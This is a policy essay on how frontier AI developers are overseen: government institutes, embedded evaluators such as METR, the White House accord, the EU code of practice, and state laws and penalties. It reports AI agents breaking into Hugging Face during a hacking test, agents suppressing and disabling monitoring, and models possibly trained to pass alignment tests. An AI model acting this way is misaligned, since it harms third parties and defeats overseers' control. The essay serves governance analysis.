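Britain's AI Security Institute is a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from leading AI companies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and describes it as the best-funded agency of its kind. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which is nearly two years' spending at the current rate.

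The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards but doesn't police companies. According to Mint, the center gets $10 million a year. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its own search for incidents, a rate that would use up the center's annual budget in less than three weeks.

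The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many work on general AI policy or support for industry. Of the three agencies, only the AI Office enforces a law. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts it appoints, and require changes.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
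|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research and testing | Testing and standards | Enforcing the AI Act on general-purpose models |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement with the developer, often before release | By agreement with the developer, often before release | By legal demand, mainly for models on the European market |
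| Power over a release | None | None | Can require safeguards or withdrawal |
| Publication | Publishes results but leaves out dangerous details | Publishes some results, including critical ones on Chinese models | Can publish, but must protect trade secrets |

AI developers also supply some of what governments need. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, reports that a new British biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, about three times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. The programme has no role in judging AI companies, so the gift creates no direct conflict of interest. But ministers who rely on the gift may be less willing to confront either company.

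### Testing a model and deciding what happens to it

The institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good example of what an expert agency can do. Anthropic had not released the model to the public, but had given it to selected organisations so they could find weaknesses in their own software. The institute first set it a series of puzzles, each with a deliberately flawed program and a hidden piece of text to steal. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

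The institute also put the model in a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are statistically consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended company.

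Few outsiders could have run this test, because building a realistic network takes specialists. The institute can also test models from competing companies on the same network, which makes the results easier to compare than those in each developer's own reports.

But the institute had no power to act on what it found. If it had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous even for a limited release, it could have advised Anthropic or ministers, but Anthropic could have ignored the advice. The FAA had the opposite problem with the 737 MAX. It had the power to reject the plane but didn't understand it well enough. The EU AI Office has the legal authority that the British institute lacks, but that authority will be of little use unless the office can hire or borrow people with comparable expertise.

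An agency without authority can still inform others' decisions. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use the gap to estimate how long restricting one company's model would keep others from getting the same abilities.

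Britain is also spending £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The money addresses the shortage of investigators, but the unit will still need legal powers to obtain logs from companies that refuse to hand them over.

### Who chooses and pays private evaluators

METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for years. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR depends on donations and takes no payment for this work, although the companies give it free access to their models. On its website, METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

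Refusing fees deals with only part of the problem that the Gujarat experiment tried to solve. The experiment also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, whereas AI developers still choose theirs. The effect is visible in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which labels most of the past evaluations it lists "partnership". The three labelled "no company involvement" all concern models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. METR can't examine a closed model in the same depth unless the developer agrees, so a developer can influence an evaluator by controlling access as well as pay.

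METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August 2026, also depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and METR's *Featured Research* lists it as a partnership. METR concluded that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. The inquiry was valuable because outsiders had no other way to check OpenAI's explanation of its agents' behaviour.

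But the inquiry was about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An invited evaluator would find it much harder to investigate whether managers should have acted on the warnings that one OpenAI team noticed in May. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX could demand internal documents from Boeing, but METR had no such power over OpenAI.

### What became of the September pledges

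On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its first embedded team about five weeks later. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

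Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, but their partnerships are at an earlier stage. Anthropic has therefore carried out its pledge with one organisation so far.

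OpenAI took longer than Anthropic and offered outside assessors less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce builds tools for examining models' behaviour. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

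| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, starting in early December |
| What they may see | Much of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Code, training data and results that bear on agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, records of past runs and safety documents |
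| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information | Two reports, with redactions that OpenAI may not request merely because a finding is unfavourable | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the organisation's access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

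METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Transluce does, though only on one project. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within it. METR can therefore look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, including ones OpenAI didn't think to ask about.

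Assessors' contact with employees is one of the main points of dispute. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of Nightingale, which helped expose the German wiki incident, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

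This restriction matters because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. An outsider with thousands of records might never find the one that shows managers overruling their safety staff, but a worried engineer could quickly point to it. Few engineers will do so if their employer must be told about the conversation first.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four appointments but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments but doesn't require employee-like access. By the end of November, OpenAI had therefore plausibly begun to honour its commitment under the accord, but not Altman's stronger promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

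### What evaluators can tell the public

Publication terms were difficult to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to one of Reuters' sources.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the same fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test. Apollo can look for evidence in the records it is allowed to see and, if it finds none, ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

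OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, because facts that embarrass a company are often commercially sensitive too, and Apollo can't judge a reason for withholding information without knowing what the information is.

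METR's study of how quickly Anthropic is developing its models shows how much redaction can remove. Under an arrangement that predated the embedded team, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and thought much of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do AI research.

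Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing from the argument, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

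Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

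This argument is a reasonable case for keeping the evidence from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from a government agency that can protect secrets. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its members may take the findings seriously, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so no public authority is certain to see the full report.

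### When an evaluator disagrees

An evaluator can embarrass a company by refusing to endorse its safety case, but can't stop the company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before automating it completely.

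METR could publish this criticism, which is evidence of its independence, but the company was free to disagree and carry on. A listed company faces more serious consequences when an auditor refuses to approve its accounts, because stock exchanges and lenders usually require a clean audit opinion. No comparable rule required METR's approval for training or releasing a model.

The next risk report, published in August, led to a narrower disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold and that the public report had understated how much development was accelerating. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. Anthropic may have heard METR's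 concerns sooner, but such a long delay in making an early warning public leaves everyone else little time to respond.

A negative review might never appear if the evaluator has weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the same August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most serious risks. It is in Anthropic's lowest tier, so it can publish its findings only if the company agrees. Anthropic let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report and says it will consider granting it more access and stronger publication rights.

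### Outsiders make mistakes too

Some of the test-environment errors that came to light in 2026 have been traced to Irregular, an outside contractor that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Hiring an outsider to examine a model doesn't make the examination safe, and it gives another organisation the chance to make a dangerous mistake. The developer still has to choose a competent contractor and check its work.

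Companies have a legitimate reason to ask how well an evaluator protects itself, because an organisation with access to several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that let them run publicly available models at its expense. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

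METR also checked its own evaluations for agents that had hacked third parties and reported that an initial scan found no evidence of any. Outsiders should be cautious about this kind of self-reported result when it comes from a developer. A second organisation could check a sample of METR's records.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Because two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI assurance levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, showing how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from an audit of limited duration at level 1 to continuous checks at level 4 that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The audits would cover a company's released products, internal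 use of AI, information security and safety decision-making.

A system like this would make it harder for a company to present a brief, narrow review as proof of safety. For example, Transluce may find serious flaws in OpenAI's alignment tests during its six-week pilot. But if it finds none, that will provide very little evidence about the security of OpenAI's model weights, because Transluce isn't examining them.

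Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest a more limited review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. They describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who conducts the review, what the reviewer sees, how much the public learns and how the findings affect decisions about a model. They acknowledge that reviews cost money, could expose secrets and might damage a company's reputation.

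Compliance reviews would address the main weakness of studies based on published documents, because the reviewer could check whether a company had run a test it promised. But the reviews would not correct a framework that requires too little of the company. Outside certification of Responsible Care had the same limitation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions whether anyone is ready to audit the largest risks. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Without an accepted standard to apply, an auditor can offer only a judgement. Cotra would rather companies publish more of the underlying evidence, so that other researchers can debate it and eventually develop standards.

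Her objection applies much more to questions about risk than to questions about conduct. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran a test on the date it gave, who had access to the model weights and whether managers followed the approval procedure. For the harder questions about risk, METR has proposed specific studies that developers could take part in. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes one that would examine a developer's internal incidents and assess whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse problems. Another would investigate whether a company's own agents could do serious harm without being caught.

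### Knowledge and capture

Evaluators need to be close to a company to understand it, and closeness can make them lenient even if nobody pays them. METR was unusually open about this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is easy to defend, but they all favour the companies.

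Even an honest evaluator may soften its criticism. METR believes that assessments make AI safer and needs access to carry them out, so it may reasonably decide that one harsh sentence in a report isn't worth risking the next assessment. A company benefits from this reasoning without having to threaten to withdraw access.

Commercial ties can create a stronger version of the same problem. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might receive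 such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help if the periods are long enough.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners represent a public authority, and the bank can't send them away. But legal authority doesn't prevent capture. A 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis.

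Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce the risk, but those who leave after a few weeks may never learn enough to find a hidden problem. One solution is to keep a resident team that knows the company well and have a second team repeat part of its work without warning. The second team should have no continuing relationship with the company, and someone other than the company would have to choose it. A public agency could choose the team and read the unredacted reports. In Britain and the United States, though, the agencies with the most relevant expertise would still need the company's permission to send anyone in.

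## Laws, penalties and proposals that would back the promises

A law can let an agency inspect a developer without its permission and penalize it for breaking a promise. Since 2025, frontier developers have accepted fairly similar duties with very different legal backing. The White House accord has no legal backing of its own, the European Union's code of practice rests on a statute with large fines, and American states have passed laws with small fines.

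### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

The text is about a page long and describes four layers of control, summarised by Infosecurity Magazine. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then does its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

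The accord improves on the earlier promises in one respect. The companies promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the promise isn't limited to released models, it also covers tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, which the commitments of 2023 and 2024 did little to address.

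The accord leaves companies in control of nearly everything that would make their promise enforceable. It provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. The company has no duty to publish the findings, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for ignoring them.

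In November, OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as part of its commitments under the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials set when they met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

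These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the auditor's work is harder to check. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. An audit can also be too rushed, since the accord would accept a six-day visit as well as a six-month audit. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they knew to be less reliable than people.

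Discussing the accord, Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who checks the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would probably gain from stricter accreditation, but the gap in oversight is real. An accountant needs a licence to sign a company's accounts, whereas an AI company can call almost anyone an independent evaluator.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A court may see an agreement between competitors to slow down for safety as an agreement to restrict supply. Unlike a voluntary accord, a statute could permit such agreements under supervision.

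In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies promise little when they don't expect a law. In September, it was unclear whether to expect one. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which had provisions on risk management and outside evaluation similar to the companies' promises, and two members of the House had circulated a bipartisan draft in June. But Trump opposed federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted only that it might make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". If a federal law was unlikely, the model suggests that the companies promised about as much as they had to.

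### The European code of practice

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and then asked for help with the details. Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act does not define a good evaluation or set a limit on acceptable risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of these details, as the Dutch industry codes did for broad terms in privacy law.

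The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, rather than industry, to lead the drafting of this code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and some campaigners objected that this gave the companies an unfair advantage. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act.

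In the Dutch privacy talks, the industry wrote the text and the authority could only react to it, while in Brussels the companies reacted to drafts written by others. The companies still influenced the result, but they had to persuade a chair who did not work for them, and their critics could read the drafts.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most powerful models. A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework, much as it promised at Seoul, but must also give the framework to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, the company sends the office a report on it. It also brings in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. It reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

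Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among about two dozen companies that signed the whole code when it opened in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers were also missing from the initial list. Meta still has to obey the Act, and by refusing to sign it gave up only the easiest way of showing that it does. Staying out would be a serious case of free riding if the code stood alone.

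A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it meets its obligations, and the Commission focuses on whether the company is following the code. The Commission must also take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions. This protection is weaker than the safe harbour in the Dutch system, because following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. It gives companies a practical reason to sign, and the Commission can still act if the code turns out to be too lenient.

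Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to know how the Commission will use these powers, but its record with online platforms suggests it won't act quickly. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. Orders to restrict or withdraw a model could matter more than fines, if the Commission is willing to issue them quickly.

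The code also has substantive weaknesses. Developers still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they now have to defend them to an authority. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it is less certain to apply to models still inside a laboratory, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

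California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to do what most of them had already promised. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law partly covers unreleased models. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

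The most important change is the duty to follow the framework. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a test it had promised risked criticism and perhaps a deception case. California's attorney general can now seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

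A company can respond to penalties for broken promises by promising less. SB 53 lists the subjects a company's framework must cover, but the company decides how strict most of it will be and can lower its standard if it publishes the reasons. Lawyers have good reason to replace "will" with "may" in any document that a prosecutor could enforce. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which shows how a company can keep its legal obligations apart from its wider ambitions. A penalty for breaking a promise therefore works much better when the law also sets a minimum for what the promise must contain.

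The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer must tell the state about an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only in certain circumstances that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and were taking a hacking test at the time. On a strict reading, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in.

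New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's 2025 version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but negotiations with the governor reduced these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Crowell & Moring singles out Illinois among the states for requiring safety audits, which is the purpose of its SB 315. An audit requirement addresses the main gap in California's law, which requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but not to hire any.

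| | White House accord | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | No duty to publish one | The AI Office receives it | The developer must publish and follow it | The developer must publish and follow it |
| Incident reports | None | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
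| Outside check | An auditor the company chooses | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million a violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

State laws may not last in their present form. Congress has tried before to override state AI rules, and in June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's approach as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national one. A single standard would be simpler for companies and would cover developers nationwide. How well it secured the promises would depend on whether Congress copied the states' penalties, raised them or left them out.

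### How a fine compares with revenue

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, or roughly $380,000 a minute. At that rate, less than three minutes of revenue would cover California's maximum penalty for one violation, and about eight minutes would cover New York's maximum for a repeated violation. A fine of 3% of annual revenue under the AI Act would be $6 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

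In the earlier invented example, only a penalty above $5 billion would deter the company from skipping a safety test. A European fine could just reach that level for Meta. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, which would be too small to deter it, even though it could gain just as much from winning the race. California would have to prove 5,000 separate violations to reach $5 billion.

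The comparison understates the strength of the state laws. Most duties under SB 53 are inexpensive to meet, and a $1 million penalty is ample reason to publish a document on time. A lawsuit also brings publicity, legal costs and questions from investors, whatever the maximum fine. But these penalties can't deter a company from breaking a promise if keeping it would mean a delay of months in a race for a market.

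### When a broken promise counts as deception

General consumer law can apply to companies even when no special AI law does. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. It can also act against an unfair practice, one that causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits.

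If a company states that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and then releases a model without such a test, the statement was false and the agency can prove it from the company's records. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove false, because two competent engineers could disagree about whether the controls were robust. The accord's promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is therefore easier to enforce than its promise to control models well.

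Materiality could be harder to establish. A customer may choose a chatbot partly because its maker promised to protect her data, but she is less likely to choose it because the company promised to keep an unreleased model away from a third party's servers. Investors might care more, because a failure to do so can lead to lawsuits and delay products. As AI companies sell shares to the public, securities law will cover some of the same promises, and the injured party will be easier to identify.

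The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for its first deception. It obtains an order forbidding further deception and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 by accepting such an order, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A penalty that large could deter almost any company, but it came eight years after the original case.

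In 2026 the agency opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, in which the agency will probably demand documents and executives' testimony. These powers would let it find out what managers knew, which METR could not do as OpenAI's guest. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is wary of new rules and has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that keeps out competitors. He also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability law applies to AI, and his opposition to new law may lead him to enforce existing law more firmly.

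California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping.

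Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Giving up profits is closer than a fixed fine to the sanction in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, because it takes away what the company gained. The Unfair Competition Law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and violations can add up when a company makes a misleading claim to many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. Penalties under a general law against deception can therefore be far larger than those under a law written for AI.

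OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has been open about the incident. It has a point about the incentives, because part of Bonta's case relies on the company's own disclosures, such as its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor that searched for such problems less, or published less about them, gave him less evidence to use. If courts treat candid reports mainly as admissions of wrongdoing, lawyers at other companies will advise against writing them.

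Private plaintiffs have also sued. Duball describes a class action in which they allege that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Suits like this can compensate victims and bring documents to light, but only after someone has been harmed. They offer little protection against a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company that caused it, because that company couldn't pay the damages.

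### Licensed private regulators

Governments might get the expertise they lack from private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. It would license several private regulators to meet them, and every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the regulators' results and take away the licence of any that failed.

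The main attraction is that private firms can pay enough to hire engineers who would otherwise work for developers. Developers might also speak more frankly to a regulator they had chosen. The licence meets the objection that nobody in government backs the rules, so this is co-regulation in the full sense.

Competition could easily make private regulators less independent. If eight developers were split evenly among four regulators, a regulator that upset one client would risk losing half its income. The auditors in Gujarat were less dependent on any one client because they had many plants to choose from. Credit rating agencies also depended on the firms whose products they assessed. Before the 2008 crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed, even though the American securities regulator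 had registered the agencies.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to punish lenient regulators, which it can do only if it can see bad results. That may work for frequent harms, such as fraud using chatbots. It will not work for catastrophes, because ten years without one would look the same whether a regulator was strict or lenient but lucky. Officials would have to examine the regulators' methods instead, and would then need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. Assigning clients to regulators at random and paying the regulators from a common fund would better protect their independence, but would remove most of the competition.

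### An industry body under government supervision

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. The talks began before the September pledges.

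FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members' fees, that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine a broker or expel a firm from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, and members can appeal to the commission against its penalties. Compulsory membership prevents free riding, and government approval gives FINRA some protection from antitrust claims. A club of AI companies would lack that protection.

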